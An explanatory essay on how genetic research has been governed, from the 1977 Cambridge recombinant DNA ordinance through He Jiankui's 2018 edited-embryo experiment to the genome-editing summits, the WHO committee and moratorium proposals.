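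### The ordinance and its reach

On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to make the board's conditions law, and even Vellucci voted in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) set a fine of $200 for each day of violation and let the health commissioner close an offending facility. It also banned any experiment that the NIH considered too hazardous for P3 containment with an EK2 host. According to Park and Thacher, a separate proposal for an indefinite ban on P3 and P4 research nearly passed.

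Unlike the Asilomar recommendations and the NIH guidelines, the ordinance applied to all recombinant DNA experiments within the city limits, no matter who funded them.

The city's rules also bound people who disagreed with them. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, complained to MIT's provost that the city forbade experiments that he wanted to do and the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. He had the skill, the motive and access to a working P3 laboratory, so his case is much better evidence of effective authority than the seven quiet months before Asilomar. The new health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, was unmoved by such complaints. He thought that if no organism was safe enough for an experiment, researchers had a reason to create one.

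Other scientists took their work elsewhere. Harvard biologists borrowed bench space at MIT and at Cold Spring Harbor in New York while they waited for their own laboratory. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared that the rules would delay him, carried out important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory. This was an early case of jurisdiction shopping, and the city could not stop research done outside Cambridge.

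Harvard also tried to have Congress put the standards under federal control. Red Tape and DNA attributes much of its determination to do so to friction with the city. Congress passed no such law. In the mid-1980s the state's highest court confirmed the city's right to regulate research, in a case about toxic chemicals. Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm studying such chemicals for the Defense Department, had challenged a Cambridge ban on storing them. The court held that federal law did not override stricter local health rules, and that a town's health authorities had the final say in weighing the risks of research to its inhabitants. The city code still requires strict conformity with the NIH guidelines (City of Cambridge, *Recombinant DNA Technology*, 2022).

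### Whether the rules attracted companies

Cambridge now has one of the world's densest concentrations of biotechnology firms, with 130 permit holders by Cambridge Day's count. Some writers partly credit the ordinance. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025) write in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* that Biogen chose Cambridge for its pilot plant "precisely because" the rules were consistent, transparent and enforceable.

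In The Harvard Crimson's *The Gene Splicers Return* (1980), a Biogen lawyer praises the "degree of predictability" in dealing with the city. But companies tend to be polite about a city whose permission they need, so the internal documents that Scheffler found are better evidence. Biogen's American advisers told their European colleagues that being near MIT or Harvard was of "key importance", which in practice meant Cambridge. One investor had warned that the local committee would limit the company's work. The rules were a reason to prefer Cambridge to the towns next door, because, as a vice-president wrote, the battle had already been fought in Cambridge, while the surrounding communities were still uncertain.

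The Genetics Institute, a firm founded by the Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne, faced that uncertainty when it first chose a building in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. Some 200 residents came to discuss the laboratory. The city refused a permit and seemed ready to consider a total ban, so the company gave up on the site. It opened in Boston after another fight and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

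When Biogen approached the city in 1980, officials found that a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules and that the committee enforcing them had nearly stopped functioning. This weakens the claim that the original ordinance was stable. Biogen then helped to shape the replacement. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted a yearly permit review that could shut a plant after the company had spent millions on it, and got an annual inspection instead. The council passed the new rules 8–1 in April 1981, with Vellucci against. *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*, in The Harvard Crimson, reports that firms had to share the cost of enforcement.

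So the strong claim goes too far. The universities drew the firms to the area, and Cambridge was easier for them than Somerville because it had settled the argument and had rules they could negotiate. Genentech prospered in South San Francisco, which it had chosen partly to avoid demands for regulation. The weaker conclusion, that public control did not drive research out of Cambridge for good, still matters because opponents of a public veto often warn that it will.

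### What the board showed about lay judgement

George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work in The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually*. Praise from both sides is a good test of a panel, since the losing side has every reason to call it incompetent. Krimsky argued that the board proved wrong those who doubted that citizens could follow a complex technical dispute. Its members noticed, for example, that many assurances of safety rested on analogy and on tests under ideal conditions.

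Polanyi held that only scientists in neighbouring fields could judge a piece of research. The board judged whether the evidence of safety was good enough for the people who would live with the risk, which takes less expertise than judging whether the research was good science. It could also call on experts who disagreed with each other, which Park and Thacher consider essential to its success. A board that heard only from Harvard might have done much worse. Park and Thacher also warn that a less fair-minded official could have used the same method to appoint a very different board.

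Cambridge residents were not the only people at risk. When a reporter asked about the danger to the city, Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, answered that people came to Harvard from all over, and that if an organism escaped "we might as well be talking about the world." He meant to play down the local danger, but his answer undermines the city's claim to decide for everybody. Residents of Somerville and Boston had no vote, and neither did patients elsewhere who might have wanted the research to go faster. Vellucci suggested that the experiments might be safer in a maximum-security laboratory in some unpopulated part of the country, but anyone living near it would have had no say in his council. It is also unclear who could have drawn a better boundary, because someone would first have had to choose the members of the body that drew it.

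### Juries and polls on genome editing

A city is a very small unit for decisions about heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm that is then used to start a pregnancy. A child passes the change on to descendants who may live anywhere, and it would be hard to remove once it had spread. In *Global Citizen Deliberation on Genome Editing*, a 2020 article in Science, the political theorist John Dryzek and colleagues proposed a global citizens' assembly of at least 100 people from around the world. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. National juries have met since then, but the global assembly does not appear to have met. If it did, it would have no equivalent of the Cambridge city council, which could turn the citizen board's conclusions into law.

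A British jury met at the Wellcome Genome Campus, near Cambridge, England, in September 2022. Its 21 members heard from experts and deliberated for four days on whether there were any circumstances in which the government should consider changing the law to allow the editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. Seventeen voted yes and four voted no, though a person could vote yes and still want many years of further research. The organisers chose only people with personal experience of genetic conditions, whereas Sullivan had looked for people without a stake in the research. This gave a hearing to those who might gain or lose most directly, but it means that the vote does not represent the opinion of the British public.

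In 2020 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a survey of 20 countries. In most of them, majorities thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. Yet in 16 of the 20, majorities called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Taken literally, these answers mean that many people wanted the treatment but rejected the research that would produce it. But "gene editing" on its own may have made respondents think of designer babies, and very few approved of editing to make a baby more intelligent. Either way, a government could cite the survey to support a programme or a ban.

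Deliberation gives people a chance to notice such a conflict and to ask what a question assumes. "Treating a baby" is a loose description of editing an embryo. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* cites the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research centre, which pointed out in 2018 that an embryo before implantation is a possible person, not an actual one. Prospective parents at risk of passing on a disease can often screen their embryos and implant a healthy one. Undark also cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples who would be all but certain to pass the disorder to every embryo. A juror who learns this can change her mind, or decide that a dozen families are reason enough to allow editing. A pollster records what people think before they have heard this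 evidence. Those opinions are still worth knowing, because hardly anyone bound by a veto will have heard it either, and a jury's change of mind won't change the public's.

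## He Jiankui's edited embryos in 2018, an experiment that no one stopped

Four years before the British jury met, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, started pregnancies with edited embryos. He had trained at Rice and Stanford universities in the United States and founded a gene-sequencing company in China. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had changed. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. Dozens of people had known or suspected what he was doing, but nobody had stopped him.

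### The gene and the couples

He Jiankui used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, on a gene called CCR5. The gene codes for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. Some people inherit a version that lacks 32 base pairs (the paired units of DNA) and yields no working protein. About 10% of people of European origin have one copy of this version, according to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*. One copy slows the disease and two make a person much more resistant to HIV, although some strains enter cells by another route. He Jiankui wanted to disable the gene in embryos so that the children would have this resistance for life and could pass it on.

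The children did not need the edit to be born free of HIV. In each couple the husband had the virus and the wife did not, and the team washed the virus from the sperm before fertilising the eggs. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust' behind the world's first gene-edited babies* (2019), an investigation by the journal Science, reports that He looked for couples who had suffered from the stigma of HIV and wanted to spare their children the same. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company, told him that the treatment was itself "feeding fear about HIV".

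Eight couples joined the experiment. According to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019), one couple withdrew, five did not conceive, one had the twins known as Lulu and Nana, and one was still expecting a child in January 2019. A court later confirmed the birth of a third baby. It is doubtful that the couples understood the experiment well. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Making sense of it all* that the consent form called the experiment "AIDS Vaccine Research", and say He did not tell the couples that sperm washing could already protect a child from the father's infection.

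The edits did not achieve what he had promised. Neither twin has the natural 32-base-pair deletion, so nobody knows whether their altered genes have the same effect. He claimed to have disabled both copies of the gene in Nana, as The Economist's *The affair of the gene-edited babies rumbles on* reports, but he admitted that the other girl still had a working copy and would not be protected. Scientific American adds that the edits fell well short of reaching every cell, and that researchers have linked CCR5 to other traits, including vulnerability to flu and West Nile virus. Chen and colleagues also report unintended changes elsewhere in the girls' DNA. All this rests largely on He's own data. The geneticist Kiran Musunuru nevertheless had no doubt that the editing was real, according to the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing's *Science or science fiction?*

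### The hospital, the university and the rules

An ethics committee should have been the first obstacle. In March 2017 He submitted an application to HarMoniCare, a private hospital in Shenzhen. The application carries the signatures of seven members of the hospital's ethics committee. The hospital later said that it suspected forgery and that the committee had never met to discuss the application. Provincial investigators also concluded that the approval was fake. When Science published its account, the authorities had released no proof and He had admitted nothing in public, but he pleaded guilty at his trial a few months later. Even a genuine approval would have been a poor safeguard, because the committee's chairman had once been a director of He's company. No one exposed the forgery until the twins had been born and a second pregnancy had begun.

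The university said it had been unaware of the research. According to the investigators, He Jiankui had raised the money and organised the team himself, so he did not need the university's approval for a grant. But he held the first consent meeting on its campus, in June 2017, with two outside scientists present. One of them, Yu Jun, a co-founder of the Beijing Genomics Institute, told Science that he pays "very little attention" to things that are not his business, and that he had been chatting about something else and did not know of any plan to implant edited embryos.

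Chinese rules also forbade the experiment. Ethical principles that two ministries issued in 2003 prohibited implanting a genetically modified embryo in a woman. Chen and colleagues describe these principles as unequivocal but not legally binding, and say that China then had no explicit, binding law on changing the human genome. The investigators described the work as "explicitly banned by relevant regulations", which is true of the 2003 principles but overstates their legal force. A separate rule barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, and He Jiankui evaded it by having other people give blood in the volunteers' place.

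Some officials may have known about the experiment. Science obtained a text message in which He Jiankui said he had discussed the timing of the announcement with a "Mayor Xie", whom two people close to him identified as a district deputy mayor. The official did not answer the journal's questions. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, thinks the Chinese government must have known everything, given how closely it watches its citizens. Church's view is a guess, and the text message is evidence about only one local official, shortly before the news broke.

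Scientists abroad had issued warnings but could not enforce them. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing before researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge admit in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community* that this statement failed to stop He Jiankui. Both men helped to write the statement, and Baltimore had also helped to organise Asilomar. Unlike the biologists of 1974, He Jiankui did not depend on a small circle of colleagues. He had money from the city of Shenzhen and from investors, and a tool that laboratories all over the world were using.

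### The scientists who knew

He told many people about his plans. Ryan Ferrell, his publicist, has counted about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected. Several were prominent American scientists, and most of those who have spoken about it say they advised against the experiment.

Stephen Quake, who had supervised He at Stanford, says he discouraged the experiment and later urged He to get proper ethical approval. When Quake heard in April 2018 that a woman was pregnant, he replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Mello wrote back that he would "rather not be kept in the loop on this." Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, spent at least half an hour in January 2018 telling He why the idea was wrong, and assumed he had dissuaded him. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, tried to slow He down over several conversations. Stanford later cleared Quake, Porteus and Hurlbut,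 but did not publish details of its review.

None of them alerted anyone who might have intervened. *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that some defended their silence by saying they had been uncertain what He intended. The law professor Henry Greely gives other reasons a scientist might keep quiet in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* (2019). Researchers share unpublished work in confidence so that rivals cannot steal it, and an informer may lose collaborators or face a libel suit. It was also unclear whom to tell. Porteus said he had thought about reporting He but did not know where to go, and a professor in California could hardly be expected to know which office in Shenzhen would act.

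Greely still thinks the scientists who stayed silent should have spoken up, and is largely convinced that scientists need a duty to report such work. He is less sure of the details, including whether a suspicion is enough, whether the duty covers unethical research or only illegal research, and who would sift out complaints from jealous rivals. Chen and colleagues base the duty on professional codes, which require scientists to report misconduct even when doing so puts them at some disadvantage. They accept that private correspondence deserves protection, but not when it reveals an experiment like this one. They also call the silent scientists partly complicit, because disclosure would have ended the experiment.

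Earlier publicity could plausibly have stopped the experiment, which ended within days of becoming public. He Jiankui entered the trial in China's official registry in November 2018, after the twins' birth. The reporter Antonio Regalado found the entry and broke the story in MIT Technology Review. On 29 November the government ordered the team to stop, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018). Several people had known about the twin pregnancy since April, and the woman carrying the third child was still in early pregnancy in late November. A public warning in the spring or summer would probably have prevented that second pregnancy.

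### The trial and the new law

The university dismissed He Jiankui in January 2019. On 30 December that year, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that of two colleagues from medical institutes, one received two years in prison and the other a suspended sentence of eighteen months. All three pleaded guilty. KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China* notes that the trial was closed to the public. Outsiders therefore could not examine the evidence of forgery.

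The crime was illegal medical practice. None of the three had a doctor's licence, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, and the court found that they had deliberately violated state regulations by using gene editing in reproductive medicine. The state could punish He, but only with an offence that was not written for heritable editing. Licensed doctors who did the same experiment might have been harder to convict.

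China's principles of 2003 had no criminal law behind them, but its current rules do. Amendment XI to the Criminal Law, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo in a person or an animal, punishable by up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones. In 2024 the science ministry published ethics guidelines for human genome editing research, which continue to forbid clinical research on heritable editing for now.

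He Jiankui has since left prison, Hunt reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge know of no further attempt at heritable editing, but they are reluctant to credit the summit statements for this. His prison sentence and the experiment's poor results may each have done more to discourage others.

### A broken norm or a checklist

Baltimore and Lovell-Badge think He broke a clear norm. They call him a rogue scientist and consider the experiment irresponsible because the conditions of the 2015 statement had not been met. His own words support them. At a small meeting in Berkeley in January 2017, he said it would be "extremely irresponsible" to create gene-edited people before solving the safety problems. He applied for ethical approval about five weeks later. Greely adds that scientists had repeatedly named conditions for heritable editing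 and said they were not yet met, which amounts to a moratorium whether or not anyone uses the word.

On this reading, self-governance needs better enforcement. Greely wants journals and funders to shun He, so that no ambitious scientist sees such an experiment as a way to get ahead. Greely cites Martin Cline, whose career never recovered from his unauthorised gene therapy. But shunning works best on people who need their colleagues' support, and it comes after the children are born, whereas a reporting channel would help earlier. Richard Hynes of MIT, who co-wrote a 2017 US National Academies report on the subject, concedes that self-regulation failed here but still sees it as a useful addition to government regulation.

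J. Benjamin Hurlbut, the historian who criticised the legacy of Asilomar and is William Hurlbut's son, blames the scientific leaders as well. His *Decoding the CRISPR-baby stories* (2021) argues that stories about how science progresses and how heroes are made shaped He's plans. The leaders had also told him what to do first. The 2017 report said that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it called "necessarily vague", and it appointed nobody to decide whether a particular experiment met them. Hurlbut therefore thinks that He followed the leaders' approach to its end, and that calling him a rogue lets them avoid asking what they contributed.

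There is good evidence that He at least presented the report this way. In his ethics application, he told the hospital that the US Academies had approved embryo editing for serious disease "for the first time", according to MIT Technology Review's *Who has the authority to say yes or no to gene-modified babies?* The Academies are an advisory body and had approved no such experiment. Over dinner with the summit's organisers in Hong Kong, he said, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria." Neither statement proves that he believed it, because he wrote the first to make the experiment look acceptable and made the second when he was already in trouble. Hurlbut is not a detached observer, since he had long conversations with He before the news broke, and Greely lists him among those who should have spoken up.

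He Jiankui did not meet the report's criteria on any fair reading. One of them, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *For Rules on Creating ‘CRISPR babies’ from Edited Embryos* (2019) explains, limited editing to genes "convincingly demonstrated" to cause the disease. The ordinary form of CCR5 does not cause AIDS, but leaves a person as open to infection as most other people. Hynes says it is "straining the facts" to claim that the report gave He permission. The bioethicist Alta Charo, who also helped write it, doubts that a call for a moratorium would have stopped him. She may well be right, given how much he was prepared to hide.

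But Hurlbut's main point still holds despite these replies, because a researcher can misjudge conditions, honestly or not, when nobody else has the job of judging them. The Asilomar letter had the same weakness, but a conference decided when to resume, and in 2017 no equivalent body existed for heritable editing. Better enforcement by scientists would not satisfy Hurlbut, who wrote in slides for a 2019 policy summit, "Self-governing science is rogue science". He thinks the public should decide whether a line of research goes ahead and what counts as progress. In *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (2019), he, Jasanoff and Saha also oppose leaving the rules to an international commission convened by scientific academies.

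The public might not have refused, at least in China. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, first hailed the twins on its website as a "historical breakthrough", then deleted the article after the outcry. In a 2019 survey that Chen and colleagues cite, more than 60% of the Chinese public supported therapeutic gene editing in adults and children. That question did not cover embryos, and supporters of gene therapy could easily have objected to this experiment, but He Jiankui never gave them the chance.

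## The WHO committee and the international summits on genome editing

News of the birth of He Jiankui's edited twins broke just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. The summit's organisers condemned the experiment, and in the same statement they called for a path towards clinical trials of heritable editing. Scientific academies convened this summit, an earlier one in Washington in 2015 and a later one in London in 2023. The academies could not forbid anyone to edit an embryo, but they could set out the conditions under which it would be acceptable. After the first summit, those conditions gave the public a smaller role, which was never fully restored.

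### The three academy summits

| Summit | Conveners | Heritable editing for the present | What society must do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2015 | US National Academies of Sciences and of Medicine, Royal Society, Chinese Academy of Sciences | "irresponsible to proceed" | Reach "broad societal consensus" on the proposed use |
| Hong Kong, 2018 | The two US academies, Royal Society, Academy of Sciences of Hong Kong | Still irresponsible, but time to define a pathway to trials | No mention of consensus; "attention to societal effects" |
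| London, 2023 | The two US academies, Royal Society, UK Academy of Medical Sciences, The World Academy of Sciences | "unacceptable at this time" | Permit it by law, under responsible governance |

In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the summit's organisers called clinical use irresponsible until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. Even a perfectly safe technique would have been off limits without that consensus. One of their reasons was that an edit would not stay within one country, which seems to call for agreement across borders. Yet they also accepted that each nation ultimately regulates what happens on its own territory. They did not explain whose consensus they meant or who would decide whether it existed.

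By 2018 the conditions no longer included the word "consensus". In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers still judged the risks too great for trials, but thought it "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" from laboratory technique to treatment. They wanted standards for laboratory evidence and accurate editing, checks on practitioners' competence, and partnerships with patients. Their criteria for acceptable use were independent oversight, a compelling medical need, a lack of reasonable alternatives, long-term follow-up and attention to societal effects. A research team can meet the last of these by commissioning a study, but it cannot produce a consensus. The organisers also expected public acceptability to vary between jurisdictions, so they no longer treated disagreement among countries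 as a reason to wait.

He Jiankui's experiment probably did not cause this change by itself. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* recounts that the 2017 report for the US academies had already accepted trials in principle, and that in July 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics had concluded that heritable editing could be acceptable in some circumstances. Some scientists had hoped for a global moratorium instead, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Organizers of gene-editing meeting blast Chinese study*. There is a decent argument for a pathway. He had claimed to comply with vague criteria, and precise ones are harder to bend, though only the scientific criteria were becoming more precise.

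The organisers took a harder tone in London. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) did not renew the call for a pathway, and it described public debate as important for resolving whether anyone should use the technology at all. But it did not restore consensus as a condition. It required heritable editing, at a minimum, to meet reasonable standards of safety and efficacy, be "legally sanctioned", and be developed and tested under rigorous oversight. Legality is easier to check than consensus because anyone can read a statute. It is also far easier to achieve, because one parliament can legalise the practice by a narrow majority, even though the edited genes can then spread to countries that had no vote.

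The organising committees decided what the summits' statements said, whereas the scientists at Asilomar had voted on theirs. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* points out that the Washington meeting brought together scientists, academics, ethicists and others, but that its organisers had not designed it to produce agreement among them. The 2015 statement came from the twelve members of the organising committee, ten of whom were scientists or doctors, though some news reports attributed it to hundreds of scientists from twenty countries. Some 400 people attended the London summit, including patients, journalists, civil society groups and members of the public, and others watched online. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit* describes how attendees received the concluding statement by email near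 the end, before the committee's chair, Robin Lovell-Badge, read it aloud.

### The WHO committee and its tools

In December 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, set up an expert committee on the governance of human genome editing. The committee covered both heritable editing and somatic editing, which changes non-reproductive cells and so normally affects only the patient. Its 18 members came from all six WHO regions. The co-chairs were Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, and Edwin Cameron, a South African judge. This was a wider group than any summit committee, although five of its members had helped write the 2015 or 2018 statement.

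The committee worked for two years with money from the Wellcome Trust, a large funder of medical research. It consulted UN agencies, academies, companies, patient groups and civil society organisations, sought out people whom international science policy often leaves out, and held two online consultations on its draft. In 2021 it produced three documents: a framework for governance, a set of nine recommendations, and a position paper that summarised both. *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy* describes its questions for regulators as more detailed and practical than those in earlier international reports.

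In WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021), the framework, the committee treats control over research as something that many people share. Most experiments depend at several points on somebody else's cooperation, and the committee's tools give those other people a way to withhold it:

- Funders can attach conditions to a grant, so that a researcher who breaks them loses the money.
- Patent holders can license an editing tool for other purposes and refuse to license it for heritable use.
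- Ethics committees can reject a study before it starts.
- A public registry lets outsiders see which trials researchers are planning or running.
- A confidential reporting channel gives colleagues somewhere to send suspicions about illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe research.
- Journals can check that a study had ethical approval before they publish it, and conference organisers can refuse to give it a platform.

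A determined researcher can evade any one of these measures, and He Jiankui evaded several, but evading all of them would be much harder. The reporting channel would probably have made the most difference in his case, because so many people knew what he was doing. Patents are the oddest measure, because a company or university that owns one can block a use of it wherever the patent is in force, without consulting anybody. This veto would be effective, but it would have a weak claim to legitimacy and would end with the patent.

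The committee also wrote seven scenarios to show how the tools might work together. One concerns unscrupulous entrepreneurs and clinics that expand from assisted reproduction into heritable editing. The framework's questions for regulators show what a government would have to settle if such a clinic opened:

1. Does the country permit clinical use of heritable editing, and how does it decide?
2. If not, what are the civil and criminal penalties, and how will anyone discover a violation? In particular, can individuals and institutions report one?
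3. Can a clinician offer the procedure in another country without facing a penalty at home, and what happens if that country has little or no oversight?
4. What can liability insurers, accreditation bodies and professional licensing societies do to stop it?

The danger in this scenario is realistic. The committee cites stem-cell therapies, which hundreds of unregulated clinics around the world began to offer, seriously injuring some patients. Enthusiasm for the treatments even led some national regulators to tolerate practices they would ordinarily have forbidden. But the framework leaves its questions for each government to answer. The third is the hardest, because a strict country can punish its own doctors when they return but cannot inspect a clinic abroad.

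### The limits of WHO's power

The committee acknowledged that it could encourage a coordinated global approach but "cannot mandate" one. According to a notice at the front of its framework, the document does not necessarily represent WHO policy.

WHO itself has more power than its committee had. Its constitution allows the World Health Assembly, in which each member state has one vote, to adopt a convention on any matter within WHO's competence by a two-thirds majority, but the convention binds only the states that accept it. The assembly used this power for the tobacco convention of 2003 and the pandemic agreement of 2025. It can also adopt regulations that bind every member that does not opt out within a set period, but only on a few subjects, such as quarantine, the naming of diseases, and the safety and labelling of medicines in international trade. Starting a pregnancy with an edited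 embryo does not obviously fall under any of these. A binding WHO rule would therefore probably need a convention, and a country that wanted to host the experiments could decline to join.

The registry was the easiest part of the programme to carry out. WHO opened its first phase in 2019, before the committee had finished its work, using the platform on which it already collected clinical trial records. But a registry contains only what researchers choose to enter, and He Jiankui had registered his trial too late for anyone to act on it. Most of the other tools depend on governments, funders and journals. Some of these have made changes, but it is hard to credit the framework with them. China's criminal ban, for instance, took effect in March 2021, several months before the committee published.

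National rules already covered much of the ground. The committee used a 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis, a philosopher who was one of its members, and three colleagues, who found relevant policy documents in 96 countries:

| Policy | Editing embryos or reproductive cells for research only | Heritable editing |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | 11 | 0 |
| Prohibits | 19 | 70 |
| Prohibits with exceptions | 4 | 5 |
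| Unclear | 6 | 3 |
| No relevant information | 56 | 18 |

No country in the survey explicitly permitted heritable editing, which comes closer to a worldwide rule than anything the summits produced. But the survey includes guidelines and codes as well as laws, and a guideline may carry no penalty. China's 2003 principles prohibited He's experiment but did not prevent it. The United States forbids heritable editing only indirectly, through an appropriations rider, a clause in a yearly spending law that bars the FDA from using its money to review applications for such trials. The trials cannot lawfully start without the agency's permission.

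The main binding treaty is the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, known as the Oviedo Convention, which opened for signature in 1997. Article 13 forbids any intervention that aims to change the genome of a person's descendants. Twenty-nine countries had ratified the convention when the WHO committee reported, and it requires them to provide suitable penalties for violations. These countries clearly have a duty to obey it because they agreed to it, but it does not bind the United States, China or the United Kingdom, which all have leading laboratories in the field and never joined.

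### The 2020 commission and the calls for a moratorium

A separate international commission had the task of examining safety and efficacy, so the WHO committee did not. The US academies and the Royal Society convened the commission after the Hong Kong summit, and it worked out the pathway that the summit's organisers had asked for. Its report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), concluded that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could make precise changes reliably without causing unwanted ones. Even then, the commission recommended limiting the first uses to serious single-gene diseases, in couples with little or no chance of having a healthy, genetically related child by other means. It also proposed an international scientific panel to assess whether the evidence was good enough.

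The commission acknowledged that governing heritable editing might require further mechanisms for "societal considerations", which lay beyond its charge. It examined safety, while the WHO committee examined governance and ethics but not safety. Neither was asked to decide whether society had agreed to heritable editing. The signatories of the Geneva Statement, also of 2020, were scholars and public interest advocates who demanded broad societal consensus before any decision on whether to allow heritable editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The “Geneva Statement” Calls for Course Correction on Heritable Genome Editing*. The Center is an advocacy group that opposes heritable editing, and members of its staff helped write the statement.

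In March 2019 Eric Lander, Baylis and sixteen others called in Nature for a global moratorium on clinical use. Four of the eighteen had served on the Washington organising committee, which issued the 2015 statement, but not on the Hong Kong one. One of the four was Paul Berg, who had led the call for the 1974 halt. The four thought their 2015 statement should have ruled out clinical use everywhere. They wanted a stronger measure partly because some commentators believed later statements had weakened the demand for consensus.

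The signatories proposed that governments pledge to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice and consulted other countries for about two years, evaluated the case openly, and established that its society broadly agreed. The signatories did not take consensus to mean unanimity or a simple majority. They left the judgement to national authorities, which judge public opinion on other difficult questions. This offered an answer to the problem the 2015 organisers had left open, but it means that a government keen to host the research would decide whether its own people had consented.

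The US National Institutes of Health supported the call. The presidents of the academies pointed to the commission they were setting up. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing who sat on both the Washington and Hong Kong committees, did not sign. She argued later that year that moratoriums were no longer strong enough and that the field needed regulation. Her objection has some force, because a pledge by governments restrains a clinic only if they turn it into law. *Evolved Eugenics and Reinforcement of "Othering"* similarly complains that, after the London summit, safeguards still relied on scientists' good faith and lacked an international framework convention.

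In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members mostly develop somatic treatments and would suffer if the public confused these with edited babies, so they have a commercial reason to favor restraint, though that doesn't make them wrong. A ten-year period is much clearer than a demand for consensus, because everyone can tell when it ends. But it only postpones the decision, and the ten years could pass without any discussion of it.

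### The Global Observatory's meeting in 2025

Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, two of the scholars who criticised Asilomar for letting scientists choose the questions, instead proposed an observatory for gene editing. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* describes it as an international network that would collect neglected perspectives and base its agenda on society's values and priorities. Their Global Observatory for Genome Editing held a summit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and online from 21 to 23 May 2025.

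The organisers invited specialists in disability studies, religion and law, along with artists, journalists and civil society advocates. Scientific talks were in the minority, and most speakers who discussed heritable editing focused on its social and eugenic consequences, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Fourth International Summit on Genome Editing Emphasizes Ethical and Societal Concerns*. The Center took part and approved of the discussions, so its account is favourable. Even so, it held a side event on "excluded voices", where panellists discussed how hard it is for civil society groups to take part on their own terms. Scientists still took part. Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, gave a keynote speech, according to Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025*. Matthew Porteus, the Stanford doctor who had tried to dissuade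 He Jiankui, served on the organising committees in Hong Kong and Cambridge.

The committee ended by calling for a Charter on Emerging Technologies and Human Dignity. The *Global Observatory for Genome Editing Summit Statement* (2025) gives four principles for drafting it: begin with human dignity and the common good, reconsider how innovation distributes benefits and risks, widen the range of questions, and "reimagine the limits of research". A regulator could not use these principles alone to decide whether to approve a trial. The organisers would reply that approval is the wrong place to start. In *A Reset for Bioethics*, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and colleagues (2025) want to set aside the approach that puts science and technology first. In their view, if the public hears about heritable editing only after scientists have made it safe, it is too late for the public to ask what the technology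 is for.

This is a fair criticism of the academy summits, and the meeting heard from a wider range of people. But it had no better claim to speak for the public. The organisers still chose the speakers, the committee still wrote the statement, and an audience worried about eugenics is no more representative of the public than an audience of geneticists.

### The embryo experiments of 2026

The safety condition began to look closer to being met in the summer of 2026, when two groups reported using base editing in human embryos. Ordinary CRISPR editing, which He Jiankui used, cuts both strands of the DNA, and the cell may repair the cut badly. A base editor changes a single letter without cutting both strands.

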